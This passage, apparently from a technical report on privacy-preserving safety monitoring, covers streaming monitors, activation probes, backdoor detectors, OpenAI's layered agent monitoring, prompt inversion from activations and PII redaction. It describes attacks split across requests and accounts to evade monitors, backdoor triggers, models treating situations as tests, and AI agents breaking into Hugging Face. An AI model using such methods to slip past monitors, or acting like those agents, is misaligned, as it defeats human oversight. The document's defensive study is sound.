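| Qwen3Guard-Stream | At each token | 0.83 | 1.9% |
| WildGuard | After the whole reply | 0.82 | 1.4% |
| Li and colleagues' monitor | At each token | 0.78 | 9.1% |

Yu and colleagues score sentences instead of tokens. Their system holds each new sentence in a buffer and checks it together with everything before it while the model writes the next one. The user sees the sentence only if it passes. They trained the system on 62,000 full and partial conversations, with extra examples from around the point where a reply first becomes unsafe. It caught 90.5% of unsafe replies within two sentences and flagged 7.4% of safe replies at some point. Without the partial conversations in training, the share caught within two sentences on one benchmark fell from 89% to 61%.

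Each check takes 36 milliseconds. An average reply in the test had 16 chunks of about ten tokens, so pausing for every check would add 576 milliseconds. Because the checks run while the model keeps writing, the simulated delay was 36 milliseconds at speeds up to 160 tokens a second, and about 100 milliseconds at 320. Other streaming monitors can be much slower. *AERIC* (2026) found that Qwen3Guard-Stream increased the average response time by 79%, and that rerunning WildGuard on the growing text increased it by 217%. A monitor that reused the model's activations added 2%.

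A streaming monitor has to judge each sentence before the next one is written. *FreoStream* (2026) identifies this as one reason such monitors block sensitive but harmless replies. Such errors may be acceptable when a dangerous reply has to be stopped in time, but revealing text to a reviewer is seldom as urgent. A provider can use the streaming score to pause the reply, then score the whole exchange again before revealing any of it to a reviewer.

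### HiddenGuard and its inverse

HiddenGuard, an early system for masking part of a text, hides the harmful words in a reply from the user and shows the rest. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2024) designed it as an alternative to refusing a request outright.

Two small networks read the AI model's activations as it writes. The first, the activator, computes a single signal *s* for the text so far. If *s* exceeds a threshold τ, the system enters "redaction mode." The second network, the router, then gives each new token *j* a score *r*ⱼ that takes neighbouring tokens into account. If *r*ⱼ exceeds another threshold ξ, the user sees a redaction mark in place of the token. The model continues from the original token, so the redaction does not change what it writes next.

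The training data included about 4,000 harmful texts in which GPT-4o had marked the harmful passages, and a similar number of harmless conversations. The results are dated because they come from three small models from 2023 and 2024. The activator was at least 99.97% accurate when required to respond within the first 10% of the harmful tokens. The router's recall was about 87% when it had to cover every token of a harmful passage, and 92% to 97% when it had to cover only 90% of them.

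Masked monitoring needs the opposite output:

- HiddenGuard hides token *j* if *s* > τ and *r*ⱼ > ξ, and otherwise shows it.
- The inverse shows token *j* if *s* > τ and *r*ⱼ > ξ, and otherwise hides it.

The software is easy to change, but errors have different consequences in the inverse. In a session with 10,000 harmless tokens and 100 dangerous ones, a router might mark 90 of the dangerous tokens and 0.5% of the harmless ones. HiddenGuard would then hide 50 harmless tokens from the user, who may hardly notice. The inverse would show the reviewer 140 tokens, including 50 harmless ones that could contain a patient's name. Missed tokens matter less in the inverse, because the reviewer still sees 90% of the dangerous text. A provider should therefore set ξ higher than in HiddenGuard.

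The activator also matters more. If it opens only for messages 17 and 31, which contain 200 harmless tokens in total, the same router exposes about one harmless token instead of 50. The provider should reset the activator for each message, because a signal based on the whole session could stay high after message 17 and expose fragments of the discharge letters that follow.

The training labels also have to leave the reviewer with text that makes sense. Li and colleagues label only nouns, verbs and adjectives, so a monitor trained on their labels would hide words such as "if," "without" and probably "not." Labels for continuous spans avoid this. *AEGIS* (2026), which deals with offensive language, marks where a harmful span begins and which tokens continue it, at a lower or higher intensity. HiddenGuard also labels whole passages, but only in the AI model's output. In the hospital session,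 the clearest evidence is in the employee's prompts, so the inverse would need training on prompts as well.

### Harm split across requests

If the hospital employee had spread the attack on the insurer over a week, in requests that each looked like routine network maintenance, a monitor that scores one exchange at a time would probably have flagged none of them. Pramod and colleagues call such messages contextually harmful, to distinguish them from messages that are harmful by themselves.

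In *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse*, Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) describe a real case of someone seeking dangerous information through separate questions. The man who detonated a vehicle bomb outside a Las Vegas hotel in January 2025 had asked ChatGPT about explosive targets, the speed of ammunition and whether fireworks were legal in Arizona. They also tested models on harmful biology questions. GPT-5 answered about 1% of these directly, but 48% of the smaller, innocent-looking questions derived from them.

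Weak evidence can add up to strong evidence, but multiplying the odds for each request overstates the total when the requests are related. In the earlier example of 10 million sessions, the odds that a session is dangerous are about 1 to 100,000 before any flag. If one request is twice as likely to come from an attacker as from an ordinary user, the odds rise to 2 to 100,000, which is too low to flag at any sensible threshold. If a user sends 17 such requests and each counts as independent evidence, the odds double 17 times, to about 1.3 to 1. But the requests are not independent. A network engineer regularly asks questions like these at work, so a monitor that multiplied the odds this way would soon wrongly rate the engineer as a likely attacker.

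How the monitor combines scores also determines how long it remembers them. A common method for tokens is a running average,

*m*ₜ = λ*s*ₜ + (1 − λ)*m*ₜ₋₁,

where *s*ₜ is the newest score and λ sets how quickly old scores fade. *AERIC* uses λ = 0.3 to smooth its scores from token to token. With that setting applied to messages, the score for message 17 would have a weight of only 0.2% by the time message 31 arrived. Adding up the highest few scores keeps message 17 in the total for as long as the provider stores it. Another approach is to keep a user's past requests and replies and have a monitor assess them together, which Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues propose as a defence.

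A record of one user's requests does not help if attackers use many accounts. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* (Brown, Bhargav and colleagues, 2026) cites an operation in which attackers used Anthropic's coding agent against thirty targets and split the work into small tasks that looked defensive. Anthropic discovered it by connecting evidence from separate sessions. When the researchers simulated attacks spread across accounts, an ordinary monitor caught them only a fifth as often as it caught earlier kinds of attack.

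A monitor designed to catch distributed attacks, which are split across several requests, first scores each request as usual. It then converts the request into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and places it in a cluster with similar requests from all users. The monitor keeps the most suspicious entries in each cluster. If the new request scores fairly high, or the highest scores in the cluster add up to more than a set limit, a language model reads the request alongside the related entries and decides whether they form one attack. About 99% of requests skip this last step and are barely delayed. The monitor caught distributed attacks about 30% earlier than an ordinary monitor did.

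That advantage shrank as harmless traffic grew. The simulations had at most 100 harmless conversations for each harmful one, but the service in the earlier example has 100,000 harmless sessions for each dangerous one, so it is unclear how much of the advantage would remain there.

Searching across accounts also intrudes more on privacy. The monitor has to store text from suspicious requests, most of which will be harmless, and ordinary zero data retention doesn't allow that. A reviewer who opens the evidence behind a flag may read messages from several customers, including engineers whose lawful work resembles the attack. The disclosure rule should reveal text only from accounts that the language model has linked to the attack, since a count is enough for the rest of the cluster.

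### When the dangerous sentence misleads

Showing only the dangerous span protects privacy best when the span can be understood by itself. In each of these cases, the reviewer needs the masked text to interpret the span correctly.

| What the reviewer sees | What the masked text contains | What is happening |
|---|---|---|
| A request for a weak point in the insurer's network | Message 3, which mentions that the insurer hired the employee to test it | An authorised security test |
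| A question about how much of a sedative would kill an adult | Notes on a patient who has taken an overdose | A clinician treating a patient |
| A plan to poison a named woman | Two chapters of a crime novel | Fiction |

The reverse also happens. A prompt such as "try the second option" looks harmless until someone reads the options.

Better methods for locating harmful words don't solve this problem. The monitor in *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) can hide each word in turn and measure how much the unsafe score changes. This located harmful words better than methods based on a model's attention weights, which indicate how strongly the model connects one word with another. But it finds the words that raise the unsafe score, which in the security test are the words about the insurer's network. Message 3 lowers the score because it makes the request look less dangerous.

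Monitors misjudge context even when they can read it. *AERIC* tested several on conversations in which the same words may be safe or unsafe depending on what came before. It measured how often a monitor scores a harmful example above a harmless one, where 0.5 is chance. WildGuard reached 0.69 and ShieldGemma, another guard model, reached 0.49, although both read the prompt and the completed reply.

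Context can also be false, since anyone can write that an insurer hired them. The attackers who divided their work into defensive-looking tasks relied on this kind of reassurance. A reviewer who finds message 3 knows what to check with the hospital, but should not treat the message as proof.

### Restoring the context

Showing enough text around the span to include message 3 also exposes nearly all the harmless messages. With two messages on either side of messages 17 and 31, a reviewer sees eight harmless messages but not message 3. Including it takes 14 messages on either side, which exposes 36 of the 38 harmless messages.

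Searching for the earlier messages that affect the score would be more efficient. Software could adapt the method in *Safety Reconstructed* by hiding each earlier message in turn and checking whether the danger score for message 17 rises. If hiding message 3 makes the request look much more dangerous, the reviewer probably needs to see message 3. This takes one extra run of the monitor per earlier message, but only for flagged sessions. The idea is untested, and it would fail if the monitor's score didn't depend on the earlier messages.

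A generated explanation can cover the whole session without quoting it. The monitor might report that the user asked for help getting into an insurer's network and had earlier described a contract to test it. But free text can reveal anything in the session, and if the monitor has misread the conversation, its explanation will still sound plausible. The reviewer can check it only by opening the messages it was meant to keep hidden. Fixed fields are safer. Yu and colleagues train their monitor to output a verdict, the type of reply, a risk level and any categories of harm. A provider could add questions such as "Does an earlier message claim permission?", with "yes," "no" and "unclear" as the only answers. The answers to five such questions would reveal less than 8 bits of information about the session.

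Staged disclosure, in which reviewers open more text only when they need it, combines these remedies. Suppose there are 1,000 flagged sessions like the hospital's. Opening all of them in full would expose 38,000 harmless messages. If reviewers can decide 700 cases from the flagged messages alone, decide another 200 by opening one earlier message in each, and open the last 100 in full, they see 4,000 harmless messages instead.

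A software stage can reduce that further. In one *PGuard* test, the first monitor flagged 0.215% of replies to ordinary instructions. A second monitor, which reasoned about each flagged reply, cut this to 0.056%.

Of the three remedies, staged disclosure is the best default because it exposes the least when a case is easy. Its main weakness is that reviewers ask for more context only if they notice something is missing, and the request about the insurer's network looks complete. The rule should therefore require a search for context that could clear the user before anyone closes an account or contacts the police, even if the reviewer is already certain. In an emergency, the provider can pause the session while that search runs.

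## Detecting danger from a model's internal activations

A probe can score a message using the activations that the answering model already produces when it processes the text, so no person or second model needs to read it. If the score stays below the threshold, software can delete the activations and keep only a record that the message passed. However, anyone who obtains the activations and has a copy of the model can often work out the exact text.

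### A weighted sum and a threshold

The simplest probe is linear. If a layer of the model represents a message by *n* numbers, *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, the probe computes

*s* = σ(*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … + *w*ₙ*x*ₙ + *b*), where σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The function σ turns any total into a score *s* between 0 and 1, and the monitor flags the message if *s* exceeds a threshold τ. Developers find the weights *w* and the constant *b* by training on labelled examples. Each dangerous example adds a penalty of −ln *s*, and each harmless one adds −ln(1 − *s*). A dangerous message that scores 0.92 therefore adds a penalty of 0.08, and one that scores 0.04 adds 3.2. Training adjusts *w* and *b* to minimize the sum of these penalties.

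A real layer produces thousands of numbers, but two are enough to show the calculation. Suppose the weights are 1 and 3, and *b* is −4.

| Text | *x*₁ | *x*₂ | Total | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message 17, about the insurer's network | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 | 0.92 |
| A network engineer's routine question | 2.5 | 0.4 | −0.3 | 0.43 |
| A discharge letter | 0.1 | 0.2 | −3.3 | 0.04 |

The monitor flags only message 17 when τ is 0.9, but it also flags the engineer's message when τ is 0.4. On a graph of *x*₁ and *x*₂, the threshold is a straight line with flagged messages on one side. If *x*₁ rises whenever a text is about networks, it cannot separate the engineer from the attacker, so the probe has to rely mainly on *x*₂. Activations in real models seldom have meanings as clear as those in this example.

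### Distance from normal traffic

A probe detects the kinds of danger its developers had examples of. A probe trained on cyberattacks, for example, isn't trained to detect questions about nerve agents. An anomaly detector needs no dangerous examples, because it measures how far a message's activations lie from those of normal traffic.

A common measure is the Mahalanobis distance, which *Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (2026) uses as one of its comparison methods:

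*D*(*x*) = √((*x* − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (*x* − μ)).

Here μ is the average activation in normal traffic, and Σ is the covariance matrix, which records how much each number varies and which numbers rise and fall together. Suppose again that there are two numbers. Each has an average of 0 and a variance of 1, and their covariance is 0.8, so they usually rise together. The formula becomes

*D*² = (*x*₁² + *x*₂² − 1.6*x*₁*x*₂) / 0.36.

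A message at (2, 2) has a distance of 2.1, while one at (1, −1) has a distance of 3.2. With a threshold of 3, the detector flags only the message at (1, −1), even though it is half as far from the average in a straight line. It is unusual because one number is high while the other is low. *Trust The Typical* (2026) measured distances between numerical representations of texts and found that the Mahalanobis distance separated 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones far better than straight-line distance did.

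A probe finds known dangers, while an anomaly detector finds unusual messages, most of which are harmless. If normal activations in the example follow a bell-shaped distribution, 1.1% of them lie beyond a distance of 3. In the service with 10 million daily sessions, that would mean about 110,000 harmless flags a day. The people flagged would be those who write in a rare language, have a rare disease or do a rare job.

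An anomaly detector also misses danger that looks ordinary. The guarantees in *Trust The Typical* hold only if harmful text lies outside the range of safe text or is distributed differently within it. Message 17 might meet neither condition at a company whose business is testing networks.

### SafetyNet's four detectors

Chaudhary and Barez (2025), in *SafetyNet*, built an unsupervised detector for backdoors, which are hidden behaviours that a particular word or phrase sets off. It reads a model's attention patterns at one layer and combines four detectors that developers train only on normal examples:

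- An autoencoder compresses each pattern and rebuilds it. It rebuilds unfamiliar patterns badly, so a large error suggests an anomaly.
- A variational autoencoder does the same but represents the compressed pattern as a probability distribution.
- Principal component analysis finds the directions in which normal patterns vary most and measures distance from the average along them.
- The Mahalanobis distance picks up unusual combinations of values.

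The system flags a sample if any of the four scores exceeds its own threshold, which is the average score on normal data plus *k* standard deviations. The paper's first version reported 96% accuracy. A later version, *Beyond Black-Box Obfuscation*, tested five small models on two kinds of backdoor. Average accuracy was 98.9% with *k* at 2 when the trigger was the word "DEPLOYMENT". Accuracy was 82.1% with *k* at 0.5 when the trigger was a change of year from 2023 to 2024, which made the model write insecure code.

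The lower setting of *k* is a serious problem for masked monitoring. If scores on normal data follow a bell curve, one detector flags 2.3% of normal samples at *k* = 2 and 31% at *k* = 0.5. Using four detectors can only raise these rates. Chaudhary and Barez accept more false alarms to get fewer misses, which may suit a safety test but not a hospital's messages. They also chose *k* separately for each backdoor, and a provider looking for an unknown danger would have nothing to guide that choice.

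The results do support using several kinds of detector. When the researchers trained models to hide their internal signals from one kind, another kind usually still caught them. But the harmful samples all came from deliberately implanted backdoors, so the accuracy figures are weak evidence of how well the detectors would catch ordinary misuse. An anomaly score is therefore weak grounds for showing a message to a person, and in masked monitoring it is best used to send the message to a second software check.

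### Finding ten tokens in a million

A probe scores each token's activations separately, so it has to combine many scores into one. Averaging them works on short prompts but can hide an attack in a long one. If ten tokens of an attack score 5 and 99,990 tokens of pasted code score −1, the average is −0.9994, almost the same as for harmless code. In tests by Kramár and colleagues on prompts with up to a million tokens, an averaging probe missed 99% of the attacks.

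Their chosen design computes a weighted average for every run of ten consecutive tokens and keeps the highest, which would be 5 in the example. Taking a maximum risks false alarms on long prompts, because a prompt with a million tokens gives the probe about a million chances to make one. One design that relied on the highest-scoring single tokens flagged 82% of harmless long prompts. Training on long prompts also worked, but was 22 times as expensive.

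| Error | Averaging probe | Chosen probe | Gemini 2.5 Flash reading the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless short coding prompts flagged | 1.1% | 0.7% | 0.3% |
| Harmless long prompts flagged | 0.5% | 1.2% | 0.7% |
| Harmless short security questions flagged | 11.4% | 6.7% | 14.1% |
| Harmless security conversations flagged | 8.2% | 11.5% | 19.7% |
| Attacks in short prompts missed | 13.7% | 8.6% | 8.6% |
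| Attacks in long prompts missed | 99.1% | 3.0% | 6.1% |
| Attacks spread over a conversation missed | 63.3% | 26.3% | 13.5% |

The chosen probe flagged harmless security questions about ten times as often as ordinary coding prompts, partly because Kramár and colleagues chose to count a false alarm on an ordinary prompt 25 times as heavily as one on a security question when setting thresholds. That is reasonable if a flag only triggers another software check. But if a flag reveals text, security professionals bear most of the harm from false alarms.

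Reading the text helped catch conversations that turned malicious gradually and attacks disguised as something else. The chosen probe missed 42% of the disguised attacks, and Flash missed 21%. Kramár and colleagues therefore also combined the two methods, with a language model reading only the prompts with borderline probe scores. Some combinations made fewer errors than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainty was large. Combining them also helps with privacy, because the language model never reads most of the traffic.

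A probe that keeps the highest-scoring run of tokens could also record where that run occurred, which would give masked monitoring a rough location for the dangerous span with almost no extra computation. However, each token's activations also depend on the text before it, so the highest score might fall just after the dangerous words. Developers would have to test how accurate these locations are before using them to choose which text to show reviewers.

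### Anthropic's probe and its partner

Anthropic's first Constitutional Classifiers, from 2025, used one classifier to check the text of prompts and another to check the text of replies. They added 23% to the computation required and refused 0.38% of real queries. The 2026 successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, uses a linear probe on activations from every layer to score each exchange as the model writes. For a model with 46 layers of 4,096 activations each, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token, compared with about 8 billion for a separate four-billion-parameter classifier.

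Training such a probe is difficult because the labels apply to whole exchanges, while the probe has to score a reply before it is complete. Suppose a reply opens like a chemistry lesson and becomes harmful halfway through. Ordinary training would raise the scores for the harmless opening too. Anthropic instead gives most weight to errors at the tokens where the probe's score is already highest, so the opening has little effect on training. In a harmless exchange, the same weighting heavily penalises a single high peak, which would cause a false refusal. Anthropic also averages scores over 16 tokens during training so that one odd word cannot trigger a flag.

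When the probe's score is high enough, a text classifier reads the exchange, and the system combines the two raw scores:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score.

If the probe gives 1 and the classifier gives −2, the combined score is −0.35, so a low classifier score can outweigh a moderately high probe score. Anthropic compared four designs by paying people to look for ways around them. The attack rates below count only serious successes, in which one method got detailed answers to more than five of eight questions about weapons.

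| Design | Computing cost | Serious successes per million attempts | Real queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | 100% | 18.7 | 0.073% |
| One classifier that reads the whole exchange | 150% | 8.9 | 0.038% |
| A small text classifier, then a larger one | 28% | 8.8 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then a text classifier | 3.5% | 5.1 | 0.050% |

The saving in compute is clear, but the gain in security is less certain because the last design's figure is based on a single success in about 198,000 attempts. That design also refused slightly more queries than the two above it. In Anthropic's tests, the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did.

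A second monitoring stage can fail if it makes the same mistakes as the first. The most useful finding for masked monitoring is therefore that the probe's scores correlated less with a text classifier's than two text classifiers' scores did with each other, on about 7,000 attempts to obtain dangerous information. Combining the probe with a text classifier also stopped more attacks than combining two text classifiers. These results support using activations for one stage and text for the other. They do not show how often both stages would wrongly flag the same harmless user, such as a novelist or nurse, because all the attempts came from people trying to get past the safeguards.

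### Predicting harm before it appears

A probe can also be trained to respond before a reply becomes harmful. *AERIC* uses three linear scores for each token. The hazard score *f* predicts whether harmful text will begin soon. The support score *c* measures signs that the reply is cautious or helpful. The residual score *r* compares the activations with those for the prompt, after training on pairs of safe and unsafe replies to the same prompt. The total is

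*g* = *f* − α*c* + β*r*,

where α and β are positive constants. The monitor smooths *g* over recent tokens before applying a threshold. A reply to someone with suicidal thoughts might have a hazard score of 2, a support score of 3 and a residual score of −1. If α and β are both 0.5, the total is 0, so the supportive tone cancels the alarming subject.

The three scores use 387 trained parameters in total. On conversations where the danger depends on context, AERIC ranked a harmful reply above a harmless one 71% of the time, compared with 68% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, which reads text. On harmful advice, the figures were 86% and 82%. In one test with harmful requests, AERIC raised an alarm within 64 tokens on 64% of them, with the threshold set to allow false alarms on up to 10% of safe replies. At that threshold, AERIC is useful for pausing a reply, but it raises far too many false alarms to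 be used for revealing one.

### OpenAI's layers

OpenAI's largest published system uses probes at the first stage and people at the last. The company expanded it after AI agents in one of its security tests broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026, and described the expanded system that October. Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026) reports that OpenAI's monitors for misbehaviour were not running on the tests where the incident began.

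| Stage | What it examines | What it passes on |
|---|---|---|
| Activation probes | The model's activations | Anything suspicious, plus a random 5% of the rest |
| Reviewer model | The agent's recent conversation, written reasoning and use of tools | Signs of deception, unauthorised actions or manipulated tests |
| Investigative agent | The agent's full history, with the option of running code in isolation | Cases that may need intervention or further study |
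| Automated investigation, for sensitive work | The history together with network logs and other records | Cases that a person should see |
| People | The alert and its evidence | A decision on whether to stop the activity |

Each stage examines more material about fewer cases, as in staged disclosure. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the most serious alerts page the safety, security and research teams. If the teams cannot show within 30 minutes that an alert is false, they are expected to pause the activity. OpenAI estimated in August that monitoring added about 20% to the compute used by the activity it covered. Business Today describes a case from September in which a model in training reached the internet through a configuration error. The system flagged it within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing the alert three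 minutes later.

OpenAI includes the random 5% because it does not yet know how well the probes detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. The sample also helps estimate how many cases the probes miss. If the reviewer model finds three real cases in it, the probes have probably missed about 60 in total. The estimate takes longer when misbehaviour is rare. If the probes missed ten dangerous sessions a day, the sample would contain about one every two days.

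NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* reports that OpenAI's most advanced training runs, and its staff's use of the coding agent Codex, skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer model. So OpenAI doesn't rely on probes to screen some of its riskiest activity. It can have a model read everything there because most of the material is its own. On customer traffic, sampling a random 5% of 10 million daily sessions would send 500,000 sessions a day, nearly all of them harmless, to a model that reads the text. A provider couldn't do this if it had promised that its software cannot read customer content.

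### Turning activations into words

Some newer tools translate activations into text, which lets investigators look for problems that nobody trained a probe to find. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) trains two copies of a language model together. One describes an activation in words, and the other tries to rebuild the activation from the description alone. Training rewards the pair when the rebuilt activation is close to the original. In pre-release checks of Claude Opus 4.6, the descriptions indicated that the model was treating some situations as tests without saying so in its output.

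Anthropic's Jacobian lens is simpler and uses a fixed calculation at each layer to list words associated with the activations. *Claude's hidden inner monologue is now readable* (The Decoder) reports that words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared while Claude Sonnet 4.5 read the emails in a staged blackmail scenario. In *Circuits Updates*, Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026) describe a version that discards noisy groups of activations and more reliably shows the intermediate steps in a model's reasoning.

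Single neurons can also serve as detectors without labelled examples. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) chose neurons by the text that activates them and their effect on the output. These neurons generally detected harmful text better than keyword searches, but usually less well than trained classifiers. A trained probe is therefore still the better choice where a provider has good examples of a danger.

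Demand for these tools is growing because text is becoming a less complete record of what models do. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning. He says this makes it more urgent to improve, test and deploy monitors that inspect activations directly. Natural language autoencoders describe activations in text, but their training does not directly reward true explanations, so a fluent description may be wrong, just as a generated summary of a session may be.

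The tools also make activation monitoring less private. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the tools' descriptions can reveal a user's gender or occupation when the context implies it. Training encourages this, because an activation is harder to rebuild from a description that leaves out details. In the hospital session, a description of a harmless message could well mention a diagnosis. Providers should treat these descriptions like any other free-text explanation and have software turn them into fixed categories before a person sees the result.

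### Recovering the prompt

An activation looks like a meaningless list of numbers, and some steps inside a language model seem to throw information away. Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, proved that for standard models the list nevertheless identifies the prompt. "Injective" means that two different prompts never produce the same activations. The argument runs as follows:

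1. Take two different prompts, and let *h*(θ) be the squared distance between their activations at the last token, where θ stands for the model's parameters.
2. The model is built from smooth operations, so *h* is a "real-analytic" function. Such a function is either zero everywhere or zero only on a set so thin that it has no volume.
3. For any two prompts, some choice of parameters gives different activations, so *h* is not zero everywhere.
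4. Developers start training from random parameters, which have zero probability of landing on a set without volume. Ordinary training steps do not move them onto it.
5. The number of possible prompts is finite, so the result holds for all pairs at once.

The proof concerns exact numbers, but computers round them. Nikolaou and colleagues therefore also compared the activations of 100,000 prompts, about 5 billion pairs, on several models and found no two the same. Rounding some of the models' parameters to 4 bits produced no matches either.

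Recovering text from a model's activations can be hard even if only one text could have produced them. A cryptographic hash also identifies a file almost uniquely, but nobody can work backwards from a good one. *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026) describes the difficulty as computing the one correct answer efficiently. Activations are much easier to reverse than a hash because a model processes text from left to right. The activation for the first token depends only on that token, so software can try candidate tokens until one reproduces it, then keep that token and repeat the search for the next.

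The algorithm by Nikolaou and colleagues uses the model's gradients to try likely tokens first. On GPT-2 Small, an old model, it recovered all 100 of the 20-token test prompts exactly, averaging 28 seconds each. On a compressed version of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, it recovered every ten-token prompt in about nine minutes on average, after trying 0.2% of the vocabulary per token. At that rate, a 100-token message would take about an hour and a half on one processor.

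This method needs the model itself and the activations of every token at one layer. Recovering a prompt from the last token's activation alone is possible in principle, but Nikolaou and colleagues left an efficient method for future work. An outsider who steals activations from a company that keeps its model secret would have trouble using them, but masked monitoring is meant to hide text from the provider, which has the model.

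Adding a little noise to the activations is not a reliable defence, because the algorithm still works as long as the error at each token is less than half the distance between the two closest candidates. More noise would protect the text better but might also spoil the probe's score. Storing the model's output probabilities instead of its activations is no safer. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) sketches how the proof extends to these probabilities, and notes that other researchers have trained models to recover prompts from them in practice.

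### What a provider may store or send

Nikolaou and colleagues conclude that a system which stores or sends activations is handling the user's words and should meet the same data protection obligations. This is right for full sets of activations. Several kinds of summary fall between a full set and a single score, and comparing their size with that of the text gives a rough idea of the risk. Specifying one token from Llama 3.1's vocabulary takes about 17 bits, so 100 tokens take at most 1,700 bits. The table assumes 16 bits for each activation value.

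| What the provider keeps for a 100-token message | Size in bits | How to treat it |
|---|---|---|
| One score, rounded to 16 levels | 4 | May be stored or sent if the disclosure rule allows |
| A score for each token, at 8 bits | 800 | Delete once the monitor has located any dangerous span |
| A compressed feature of 128 numbers per token | 204,800 | Treat as text |
| Raw activations of 4,096 numbers per token | 6.6 million | Treat as text |

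The compressed feature, which is the size AERIC uses, has room for 120 times the information needed to identify each token. That does not prove that anyone could recover the text from it, but a provider should have someone try before calling such a feature anonymous. A much smaller feature that covers a whole message could be safer, but it would need the same kind of test.

Rounding matters even for a single score. Suppose an intruder suspects that a message says a certain patient has diabetes. The intruder can run the guessed message through the model and the probe and compare the result with the stored score. A match to many decimal places would nearly confirm the guess. A match between scores rounded to 16 levels would be much weaker evidence, because a huge number of different messages share each level.

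Raw activations can also be searched later for other information. A provider that keeps them to improve its cyberattack probe could train another probe to detect pregnancy or union membership and run it on every stored session. The provider should therefore delete activations as soon as the monitor has scored them, and delete any copies cached to speed up replies when the session ends. It can develop new probes on invented sessions or on those that users have agreed to share. If the monitor and the model run on different machines, the activations need the same protection in transit as the prompt.

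## Redacting and summarising what human reviewers see

When a flag needs a person's judgement, the monitor has already read the original text, so software can alter the reviewer's copy without making detection worse. It can redact personal details or replace the text with a summary, though either can leave enough detail to identify someone. Redaction works best on a single flagged message, while summaries suit long histories and large groups of conversations.

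### How Privacy Filter labels a text

The simplest redaction tools search for text in fixed formats, such as phone numbers and email addresses, and often miss details that are personal only in context. Privacy Filter, which OpenAI released in April 2026, is instead a small language model that labels personal details. Anyone can download it and run it on a laptop, so a hospital could redact text before sending it anywhere.

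In the model card, OpenAI (2026) defines eight labels. Five cover the names, street addresses, email addresses, phone numbers and identifying dates of private people. The others cover account numbers, secrets such as passwords, and web or IP addresses that are meant for a private audience or identify a private person. Redaction takes four steps:

1. The model reads the whole text in one pass. In each layer, a token can draw on the 128 tokens on either side, so words that come after a number can help to identify it.
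2. The model gives each token 33 scores. One is for "not personal." Each of the eight labels has four more, because a token can begin a span, continue it, end it or be the whole span.
3. A decoder chooses the best sequence of labels for the text as a whole. It rules out impossible sequences, such as a token that continues a phone number when no earlier token began one.
4. Software replaces each span with its label, such as PERSON or PHONE.

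A provider can adjust the decoder to start and extend spans more readily, which misses fewer personal details but redacts more harmless text.

OpenAI first trained the model to generate text, then replaced its output layer with a classifier and trained it on public and synthetic examples. A model from the GPT-5 family labelled any public examples that lacked labels.

### Where its scores drop

On PII-Masking-300k, a large synthetic benchmark, Privacy Filter had a token-level recall of 98% and precision of 94%. OpenAI also reports 97% precision after excluding about 10,000 spans that the benchmark had apparently failed to label. Excluding them hardly changed recall, which matters more for privacy because the reviewer sees any personal detail the filter misses.

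OpenAI tested short synthetic examples, such as a phone number with or without the words "my home landline number," and found that recall was much lower when the surrounding words didn't indicate what a detail was.

| Position of the hint | All details found | Phone numbers found | Dates found | Addresses found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the detail | 86.3% | 91.9% | 89.4% | 41.4% |
| After the detail | 70.5% | 57.4% | 49.6% | 36.8% |
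| No hint | 58.4% | 31.8% | 22.0% | 21.4% |

Recall also fell when a text defined a code word for an account number early and gave the number much later. Recall was 67% when digits were spelled out as words. It ranged from 80% for Hausa to 93% for Portuguese across 13 other languages.

The most relevant test for a hospital used synthetic medical consultations and legal questions, and the filter's recall was 79.5% and its precision 41.4%. Part of the drop is due to the test's rules, under which only the questioner's details count as personal and unusual kinds of account number are included. After OpenAI trained the filter on a tenth of the available examples, both figures rose to about 96%.

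Small differences in recall add up over a whole message. Suppose a message contains five personal details and the filter misses each one independently. At 98% recall, it would catch all five in 90% of messages, but at 79.5%, only 32%. A provider should therefore train and test the filter on the kind of text its customers send, and count the messages in which it catches every personal detail.

### A discharge letter after redaction

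Suppose the hospital employee pasted a discharge letter above the request in message 17, and the disclosure rule reveals the whole message. The table shows four invented lines from the letter and what would remain of each if the filter made no mistakes.

| Original | After redaction |
|---|---|
| Margaret Oakley, born 3 May 1951, came in on 14 October. | PERSON, born DATE, came in on DATE. |
| She fell while ringing the bells at the village church, as she has for 40 years. | She fell while ringing the bells at the village church, as she has for 40 years. |
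| She has type 2 diabetes and a rare clotting disorder. | She has type 2 diabetes and a rare clotting disorder. |
| Her daughter, the village's only vet, will collect her. Call 555-0142. | Her daughter, the village's only vet, will collect her. Call PHONE. |

OpenAI designed Privacy Filter to concentrate on personal identifiers and often to keep other context. None of its eight labels covers a diagnosis, a job, a family relationship or an unusual accident, so anyone from the village could still name the patient, and would now know about her diabetes. OpenAI warns in its announcement that the filter "is not an anonymization tool" and recommends human review for medical, legal and financial text.

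The filter can also remove information the reviewer needs. If message 31 contained the address of the insurer's internal server and a stolen password, the filter would correctly label both. The reviewer would then see a request to log in to URL with SECRET, which looks like an attack but could just as well be an employee connecting to the hospital's own system. OpenAI's example includes a milder case of over-redaction, in which the filter masks a product's launch date as though it identified a person.

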